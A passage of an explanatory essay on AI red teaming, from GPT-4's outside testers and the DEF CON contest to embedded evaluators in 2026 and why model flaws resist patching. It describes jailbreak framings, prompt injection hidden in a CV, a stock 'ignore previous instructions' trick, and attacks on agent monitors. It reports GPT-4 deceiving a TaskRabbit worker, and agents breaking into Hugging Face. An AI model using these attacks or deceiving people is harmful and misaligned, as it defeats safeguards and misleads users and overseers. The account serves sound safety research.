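The red team also needed protection from the material it produced, a problem that testers of computer networks had rarely faced. Anthropic warned workers about the content and let them avoid topics that upset them. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. In surveys they reported little distress, and several said they enjoyed the work.

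### From a team to a dataset

Almost half of the attacks in Anthropic's study targeted the largest prompted model, because the company needed examples to train its scoring model. Ganguli and colleagues include this use in red teaming, which they describe as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. People who do the probing do not need to know one another or imitate a particular enemy, and in DeepMind's experiment a language model did it instead.

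The new meaning also left out testing how an organisation detects and responds to an attack. In 1997 the NSA's team tested whether officers would notice an intruder and know whom to call. The crowdworkers tested only how a model replied, so their attacks could not show whether Anthropic would notice someone misusing its model or how its staff would respond.

Some of this work was not called red teaming at first. Xu and colleagues called their method "bot-adversarial dialogue", and Perez and colleagues later described it as manual red teaming. The term became so broad that *STAR* (2024), a paper on testing language models, called it an umbrella term for any method of adversarially probing a system.

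The broader practice let developers compare systems, which traditional red teams could seldom do. The NSA's team could show that it had entered the Pentagon's networks, but not how much the networks' security had changed since the year before. Anthropic could collect at least 1,000 attacks on each of 12 models and see which models gave worse replies. It could also train new models on the results, although even its safer versions gave some harmful replies.

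Developers had shared less of their experience than the 2020 report recommended, although some researchers had worked at more than one of the companies. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked on the 2018 report while at OpenAI and on the Anthropic study four years later, and Ethan Perez led DeepMind's experiment before joining them at Anthropic. Ganguli and colleagues write that they had worked "in isolation" and had found no agreed answers to basic questions, such as who should do the testing and what counts as a successful attack. They published their data so that others could use it, but acknowledged that someone could also train a harmful model on it. By then OpenAI had begun to recruit outside experts to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

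## How did red teaming become an expected step before release in 2023?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In between, it had more than 50 outside experts look for ways the model could do harm. OpenAI described their work in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document setting out the model's risks, tests and safeguards. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and most details of its training data, so outsiders had little besides the system card to judge the model's safety by.

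### GPT-4's outside experts

The experts came from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had the experts test the model in those areas, added safeguards and tested again. It acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected how they probed the model on politics and values.

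Some testers did more than ask GPT-4 for forbidden text. They put the same questions about weapons of mass destruction to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours without losing accuracy. But its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, which could have delayed or ruined a real attempt. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, this system found similar compounds for sale. The tester ordered one, and it was delivered to the tester's home even though the supplier had required a university or laboratory address.

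The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. ARC linked the model to a program that let GPT-4 run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself.

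However, ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. ARC also could not train the model further for the task, as someone determined to misuse a stolen copy might. OpenAI concluded that the "current model" probably could not copy itself, but wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version. The other experts had early versions, including one with minimal safeguards, and later ones whose safeguards were still in development. The only test of the launch version mentioned in the system card was by OpenAI's own staff on 10 March, four days before the release.

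The findings helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build and which safeguards worked best. OpenAI added some of the experts' prompts to the training data and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also used GPT-4 as a classifier to check replies against written rules, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82 per cent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. That figure covers all the safety work, so the experts' contribution can't be determined from it. The remaining gaps were easy to find. OpenAI published seven harmful prompts with replies from before and after the changes, and in response to one, the launch version still wrote a thinly disguised antisemitic sentence. Users could also often get past the safeguards by telling the model at the start of a conversation to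 adopt a hateful point of view.

### Four meanings of red teaming

Three other companies described their own red teaming in July 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports on more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts first wrote a threat model that stated which information was dangerous, how someone would combine it and how accurate it had to be. They then learned to jailbreak the model through a secure connection without the monitoring applied to public users. They could judge better than the crowdworkers of 2022 whether dangerous instructions would work.

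Anthropic concluded that models could already give expert-level answers in some areas of biology, though in most areas they did not do so often. It thought the models probably gave an attacker only a little help, but could become a serious risk within two or three years. Changes to training reduced the harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect all the information an attacker would need. The company kept the details secret because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not check how it had reached its forecast.

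Google's report that month was closer to computer security. It covered attempts to steal a model as well as attacks through prompts, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out. Google's testers also considered backdoors, which make a model behave in a particular way when given a trigger word, much as the trap door in Multics opened only to the right key. The report described kinds of attack and general lessons rather than results for a particular model.

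Meta published more numbers about its testing of Llama 2, a family of language models released on 18 July. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and specialists in subjects such as election fraud and cybersecurity. Meta counted the prompts each person wrote per hour that drew a forbidden reply. For one version of the model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. As in the Facebook experiments of 2019, engineers could compare results between rounds, though the figure could also fall because testers ran out of ideas.

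Meta then let people download Llama 2, so users could retrain it to remove the safeguards. An attacker who can change the model is much harder to plan for than one who can only send it messages. A week after the release, Anthropic warned that attackers might extract dangerous biological knowledge from openly available models by training them further, if those models became capable enough.

### The contest at DEF CON

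The largest public test took place in August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' account in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave over two and a half days. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but participants didn't know which one they were using.

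Many participants were not security specialists. The organisers had brought in 220 students, and CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes an 11-year-old who got a model to give directions to a volcano that didn't exist. By contrast, a security researcher with 20 years of experience in hacking contests was often stumped. One student persuaded a model to write a love song about the Holocaust by asking it to play an actor in a musical about Hitler.

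The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give initial figures of 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were accepted. The slides state an acceptance rate of 45.39 per cent, but these counts work out to 42.3 per cent. ITPro Today later reported success rates for individual tasks from the organisers' final report.

| Task: get the model to... | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
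|---|---|---|
| Make a mistake in mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Give the user administrator rights at an invented company | 1,378 | More than half |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
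| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so these percentages show how often graders agreed with them. The 76 per cent for mathematics doesn't mean that the models got 76 per cent of their sums wrong, because a participant could ask a dozen questions and submit only the one that the model got wrong.

Asking a model to ignore its previous instructions, then a familiar trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Questions containing a false assumption worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model wrote about Qatar's large reserves of iron ore. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that ordinary users could mislead a model this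 way by accident. This was probably the contest's most useful finding, and professional attackers might have missed it because they would have been looking for more sophisticated attacks.

Judging was harder than in most hacking contests. A panel of independent judges reviewed each accepted submission and awarded points. In the task about treating some groups as less valuable than others, someone got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. According to CyberScoop, some judges thought this was only a statement about the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, disagreed because who gets to become a doctor is not random.

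The contest was also a poor way to compare companies. Some supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with several layers of safeguards. The published conversations did not identify which company's model was used. Sven Cattell, another organiser, said the agreements with the companies were more restrictive than he would have liked.

AI Village later described the 2023 contest in modest terms. Its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* called the contest a search for "single examples of the model behaving poorly". For 2024, the group asked participants to write reports that a model's developer could accept or reject. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the 2024 event "less flashy and more procedural".

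### From commitments to an executive order

By the time of the contest, red teaming was already part of American policy. On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, announced voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external red teaming for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* states that the company supported including red teaming. But the promise applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, and it did not specify how bad a result had to be before a company should delay a release.

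In September, OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts it could call on throughout a model's development instead of recruiting a new group for each release. OpenAI decided who tested what and paid members for their work, which was often covered by confidentiality agreements. Some members might contribute only five to ten hours in a year.

In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. On 25 October, the group published a definition of red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to the infrastructure around them. The definition was broad enough to include both Anthropic's tests with biologists and Google's simulated attempts to steal a model.

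Five days later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its definition of red teaming closely followed the one in the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which OpenAI had quoted in the GPT-4 system card. But the order's version covered only AI systems, not plans or organisations, so it excluded tests like the Pentagon's in 1997.

The order's main duty applied to companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than anyone was known to have used at the time. The text required these companies to report the results of red-team tests and the steps they had taken in response, though ITPro Today reported that they had to carry out the tests and send the government the results before release. NIST was to write the guidance for the tests, so the government had made red teaming a legal term before settling how to do it.

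### One term, several uses

The term probably spread quickly because several groups could use it for their own purposes. A company could show that it had tested a model before release while controlling the testers, their time and what it published. Officials could ask for red teaming before anyone had agreed how to measure a model's safety. Red teaming's record in the armed forces and computer security also made it sound like an established method. Security researchers gained access to systems that companies usually kept closed, and perhaps a new source of paid work. Austin Carson, who helped organise the DEF CON contest, called it "an industry waiting to be built".

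They could agree to use the term "red teaming" without agreeing on what the test should involve. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the AI company Cohere, told CyberScoop that red teaming for language models was "super poorly defined". She didn't oppose the practice, as her company had taken part in the contest.

Critics objected that calling a model "red-teamed" implied more assurance than the tests could give. CSET argued in 2023 that such a model was not necessarily safe or secure, because companies defined the term differently and had different resources. It considered the DEF CON tasks closer to stress testing than to red teaming, and worried that a legal requirement without a common definition would leave companies free to interpret it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) went further, arguing that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater",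 meaning measures that appear to protect people but do not.

OpenAI recognised this problem before most of its critics did. In a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, it said it was looking for clearer terms, partly "to avoid false assurances", but had kept "red team" for simplicity. The card also stated that the experts' work was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. The objection therefore applies less to OpenAI's detailed account than to the White House commitments. A company could honour those commitments by testing a model, finding serious problems and releasing it anyway.

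President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules a few months earlier but had not finalized them. Developers kept testing anyway. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites system cards for GPT-4 and later models that work with images and speech, as well as a guide to red teaming from Japan's AI Safety Institute. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still publish system cards for their major models, and the cards routinely describe adversarial testing.

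## Which earlier norms did AI developers adopt, and which did they leave?

AI developers have adopted only some of computer security's established norms. They readily adopted published reports and written agreements with testers. They rarely run surprise tests, and their protection for people who test without an invitation is inconsistent. Until October 2026, outside testers usually needed the company's approval to publish.

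| Norm | Adopted? | Practice in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and rules of engagement | Yes, for invited testers | Contracts set access, secrecy and publication |
| Threat model | Partly | Careful for weapons, often vague for everyday harm |
| Imitation of real attackers | Partly | Experts try plausible misuse, but many tests attack only the model |
| Tests the defenders do not expect | Rarely | The company usually arranges the test |
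| Independence | Partly | The company picks its testers, though a few can now publish without its approval |
| Reporting | Yes | System cards summarise results, and some testers publish their own |
| Coordinated disclosure | Partly | One developer may fix a flaw that another never hears about |
| Safe harbour | Partly | Bounties cover invited testers, while others often have no protection |
| Repair and retest | Partly | Developers retrain and test again, but outsiders may not check the repair |

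### What 168 papers leave out

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Defense Department, has compared published work on red teaming in AI and in computer security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a systematic review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about red teams in computer security. It divides a test into its common stages and charts which stages the papers mention.

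None of the 99 AI papers mentions *pre-engagement*, when the team and the owner agree on goals and rules. None mentions *scanning*, in which the team maps what it could attack, or *vulnerability analysis*, in which it decides which weak points are worth trying. They also don't describe attacks on the ordinary software around a model. All of them describe an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 security papers does.

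Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of red teaming in computer security, with mixed teams, because an attacker would try both the AI model and the systems around it and use whichever was easier. For example, if a shop's chatbot can look up customers' orders, an AI red team might spend two weeks getting it to insult people, while a security team might break into the order database without testing the chatbot.

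But the chart shows only what people wrote about. A university researcher who invents a jailbreak has no client, and so has no rules of engagement to report. Companies' contracts with their testers rarely appear in papers. AI testers do perform at least some of the missing stages, since Anthropic's biosecurity experts began with a threat model in 2023 and OpenAI's contracts contain pre-engagement terms. A count of mentions also doesn't measure how carefully a threat model was made.

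Some researchers think that models differ too much from ordinary software for this merger to work. They want separate reporting centres and bounties for AI flaws, and fear that borrowed rules would hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness counts as an AI problem or a software problem. This answers the objection well for theft and sabotage, but less well for harm that involves no break-in.

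### When the attacker is a customer

When a bank tests its security, the imagined attacker is an outsider and the victim is the bank. With a chatbot, the attacker can be a customer and the victim someone else. For example, a man with a paid account might ask a chatbot to write forty messages to his former wife in the voices of her friends. He hasn't broken into the company's computers, which are working as they should, and his former wife may never have used the chatbot.

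Generative AI changes every part of the threat model. Any customer could be an attacker, so there is no outer perimeter to test. The people who need protection include some who have no contract with the company. A bank's director may accept the risk of a weak lock on the bank's own safe, but these people never agreed to any risk. Testers also have to compare what an attacker can do with the model to what he could have done without it. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism of jailbreak research for ignoring whether a web search would have found the same material.

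There may also be no attacker at all, as when a lonely teenager gets bad advice.

Developers make the comparison with some care for the gravest dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biology experts creating their own scenarios and working through them with a version of the model that refuses nothing. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert compared with a novice. In 2023 OpenAI used "red teaming" for nearly everything its outside experts did, but it now reserves the term for attacks on particular safeguards and no longer applies it to this kind of exercise.

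Everyday harm seems to get vaguer treatment. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative models or work closely with those who do. Asked whom they were trying to protect, one said people who believe others too easily, another said teenagers, and a third named only the customers of the company's own shopping platform. Few had drawn on any research about users. One company recruited unusually aggressive customers to join its professional testers, which helps it anticipate malicious users but does little for the people who get hurt. Experts are not a reliable substitute either. A company building a therapy chatbot brought in psychologists, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed users when a machine asked the questions.

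### Contracts without surprise

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers may use their results for research but must get the company's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. The company says it checks drafts for secrets and factual errors. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

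Testers normally get a model that is meant for release. For questions that require more access, OpenAI has also supplied versions with fewer safeguards and let testers read the model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before it answers. Testers can use these notes to spot a model that is doing badly on purpose.

Compared with a bank's rules of engagement, the excerpts contain little about what testers may do and much more about what they may tell other people. OpenAI chose the excerpts to explain its publication terms, so the full contracts may include more rules on conduct.

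A developer can imitate real attackers well because it has records of how people try to misuse its models. Sinha and colleagues recommend building attacker profiles from such records and updating those profiles often, much as a threat intelligence firm does for a bank.

Among AI developers, the surprise test has almost disappeared. OpenAI lists three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by experts. In all three, the company knows who is testing and supplies the model or the evidence. Such tests, like the crowdworkers' attacks of 2022, can't show whether staff would notice someone misusing the model. Testers could find out by opening ordinary accounts and running a six-week fraud against invented victims, while only two or three executives knew about the test. A model's unpredictability would not prevent this.

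In the summer of 2026 OpenAI allowed something closer to a traditional penetration test. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, each sent one researcher to look for ways around the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices they used never left the building. In three weeks they found several weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for the company.

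OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards in use. They had not verified this when they published a short summary in October. In computer security, the obvious next step would have been for the people who found the flaws to test again.

### Testers without an invitation

A company could sue someone who tests its model without a contract, or it could close the tester's account, which takes much less effort. A researcher trying out jailbreaks looks just like a customer who wants forbidden help, so a filter may ban both.

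*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules, and under a *technical safe harbour*, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, because a protected account would be very useful to a criminal and a company might favour researchers friendly to it. The paper therefore suggests that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, and that researchers who lose their accounts should have a transparent way to appeal. Vetting would still leave out people who find a flaw by accident, such as a student.

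*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposed ways to handle flaws after someone finds them. It recommended a standard report form, so that a developer could reproduce the problem and judge its urgency, and common rules of engagement for researchers. It also called for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour, and for new infrastructure to pass each report on to everyone it might concern.

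Passing reports of flaws on to other developers matters because the same attack often works on several companies' models. Sinha and colleagues cite a method for extracting a model's training data. Its discoverers told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues blame researchers as well as companies, since researchers often publish attacks without following the usual disclosure steps.

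Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a range of dangerous questions, and in 2025 OpenAI offered up to $25,000. Both companies chose who could take part, and OpenAI required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. This is closer to hiring extra testers than to protecting researchers the companies didn't choose. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the usage policies of leading developers often still gave good-faith researchers no protection.

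### Inside the company

Internal testers can work without a safe harbour, but they need the independence, access, time and senior support that let the Navy's submarine analysts keep working for decades. Many of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed lacked at least one of these four.

Late testing was a common problem. Eleven said red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it came just before release. A serious finding at that stage causes delay and expensive rework, so managers have a reason not to want one. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that the blue team should win because that would save trouble later.

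Another tester's team was attacking an AI system for forecasting the weather. The system's managers enjoyed the fake disaster reports the team made it produce, and considered using them to promote the product on social media. Then the team got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that fed it, which the defenders had no way to fix. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, much as the controllers of Millennium Challenge took over Van Riper's forces once his success threatened the schedule.

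The testers also tended to have little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Elsewhere the same people attacked the model and proposed the repairs, which removed any chance of surprise. One interviewee noticed that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults where the training leads them to expect faults. The Defense Science Board had described the same drawback of working closely with the blue side.

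Rules from outside did not always help. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the model to use them, which did not test for harms missing from the list. An engineer at a shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would pursue the least compliant.

The 17 people were recruited partly through one another's contacts. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and several worked at universities. Their accounts show that the old ways of neutralising a red team also work on an AI red team, but not how common such pressure is at OpenAI or Google, where red teams have more money and different rules.

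### The pledges of September 2026

Outside testers are harder to pressure, but a company can still decide what they see and what they say. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around this by running their own safety tests on each other's models and publishing the results. Competitors have little reason to be lenient with each other, but according to OpenAI, the exercise covered only models already on the market.

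In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. That June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The post reporting its findings (METR, 2026) includes a "note on independence" disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

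The push for deeper access followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that some of the worst risks come from models a company is using internally, and depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

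In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and look at how it trained its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

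Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had written an open letter opposing such commercial ties. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

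The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
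| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would, outside a few closed subjects | Approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI |
| Closed to the team | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
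| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not because it is unflattering |
| Answer to a redaction | METR may say publicly whether it was justified | Apollo may explain how it affects the conclusions |

Apollo's team also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or the team can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so.

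Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but fell short of Altman's pledge. He is clearly right about access, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask for more people to be approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's agreement with METR gives METR more freedom in one respect, since METR sets its own priorities, though only within a single large training run.

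Staff may be wary of talking to outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI gives them reason to be careful, whichever side is right. In October, the company dismissed three employees, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

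Anthropic's terms are closer to its pledge, but they apply in full only to METR. Reuters describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest tier and still needs approval to publish.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The terms came out a month later and partly answer this objection by leaving METR free to publish, whereas Van Riper's report stayed secret for 22 years.

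An embedded evaluator can embarrass an AI company in public, but cannot turn to anyone with the power to punish it or order changes. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but those examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank. The Navy's submarine analysts had a senior official who could order changes.

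### Who questions the plan?

Soldiers and intelligence analysts used red teams to challenge plans and beliefs as well as to attack defences. On one view, AI developers adopted the attacks but not the challenges to plans and beliefs. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to cover a system's whole development as well as the resulting model. At an AI company, that could mean assigning someone to argue that the release date leaves no time to act on the tests, or that the monitoring would catch only the kind of fraud seen last year.

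Developers do some of this under other names. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, its staff retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside reviewers then spent several weeks criticising the experiment. OpenAI changed parts of it and explained why it rejected some of their advice. Apollo's task at OpenAI is to test four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers. This is much closer to the contested assessment at the port than to a jailbreak competition.

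In both cases, though, the company chose the safety question that the outsiders started from. Neither group's task was to argue against building or releasing the model. Zenko had found leaders elsewhere just as reluctant to let a red team question their ideas.

Developers have reasons for limiting outsiders to narrow questions. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated the experiment. Anthropic says some of what it knows would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. CNA reports that companies also worry that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. These are fair reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. But a company could also assign its own employees to argue against the next release, without having to reveal anything to a rival.

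## Can a flaw found in a generative model be repaired like a software bug?

A developer can often make a flaw in a generative model harder to exploit, but can seldom remove it the way a programmer removes a bug. Suppose the port authority adds a form and a chatbot to its website. Haulage firms enter a container number in the form to find out when they can collect the container. The chatbot, built on a generative model, answers questions about the port.

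### A bug and a bad answer

The form's program inserts the haulier's text directly into a database command. A tester types database language instead of a container number, and the database runs it and lists every firm's containers. This is *SQL injection*, named after the language that most databases use. The port's policy lets a firm see only its own containers, so nobody disputes that this is a flaw. The cause is a line or two of code, which a programmer rewrites as a *parameterised query*. This keeps the command separate from the haulier's text, so the database can't run the text as a command. When the tester repeats the attack, it fails.

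Next, the tester asks the chatbot when the ferry berth is unattended, and it says nobody is there between one and four in the morning. Both a driver with a late delivery and a saboteur might need to know that. The port decides that the chatbot should refuse such questions, so the supplier trains the model on a few hundred examples of refusals and adds a filter for questions about guards. The tester repeats his question and the chatbot refuses. Then he asks when a driver could find someone at the berth to sign for a parcel, and it tells him. The chatbot also refuses to answer a passenger who asks whether a guard can help with her wheelchair.

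### No complete specification

The form broke a rule that the port could state in one sentence. Bell and LaPadula had likewise put the military's secrecy policy into a few exact rules in 1973. Nobody has written such rules for harmful text. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference from the experience of Microsoft's AI red team. Testers can usually reproduce an ordinary security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, they may not know how often it would work, why it worked or which other prompts would work too. They also need a detailed policy to decide whether the answer counts as harmful.

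Sometimes a flaw shows up only across many outputs. The Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss but not their sex. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss breaks no rule, so any harm lies in the proportions. Before fixing the generator, somebody has to decide whether women should make up half of the bosses shown, the same share as among real bosses, or some other share. A programmer fixing a database form doesn't have to make such a decision.

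### Why more training is not a patch

The Microsoft team also found ordinary bugs. One video-processing service used an outdated component that let an attacker reach the service's internal systems with a specially made video file. The team could cite a numbered entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and the service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another operation, a model that could read pictures usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the words were inside a picture. Here the team could only write that the safety training was insufficient, which doesn't tell an engineer what to change.

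Sinha and colleagues make the same point more generally. Common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a wrong access setting, but it is often hard to learn why a model failed. Researchers sometimes do find the cause, as when DeepMind's team traced a chatbot's offensive joke to its training text. But deleting every copy of the joke from that text would not stop the model from generating a similar one.

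The number of possible inputs makes this worse. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments can receive about 10⁹⁴ different messages of just 20 fragments. The port's form also accepts a huge number of inputs, but the parameterised query handles them all the same way, so the programmer doesn't have to imagine the attacks. Training on refusals covers only the examples and whatever else the model happens to treat as similar.

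David C (2025), of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into material that a model will read. For example, a job applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him. This resembles SQL injection, but a database processes commands and data differently, while a model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can lower the attacker's chances by marking the CV as data and training the model to ignore instructions in it. Filtering out known phrases is less effective because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

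Repairs also have side effects. The port's passenger lost a useful answer, and when Facebook's researchers retrained their filter in 2019, a larger share of its flags were wrong. Retraining a model changes parameters that also produce its good answers, so the developer has to test those answers again. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair may introduce new risks and recommend that attackers and defenders work together through several rounds.

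### Two proofs and their assumptions

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of training or filtering could be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before the user types anything, and safety training makes it small. But if the prompt contains sentences that the bad source would be much more likely to write than the good one, the model continues more like the bad source. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are.

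Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ. They prove that some prompt will bring the whole model's average below γ + ε, for any small ε, and that it needs a length of only

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

They estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 for the Llama models they studied, and that β is between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If further training made the bad source a thousand times rarer, the formula would give 3.1, so one more sentence would be enough.

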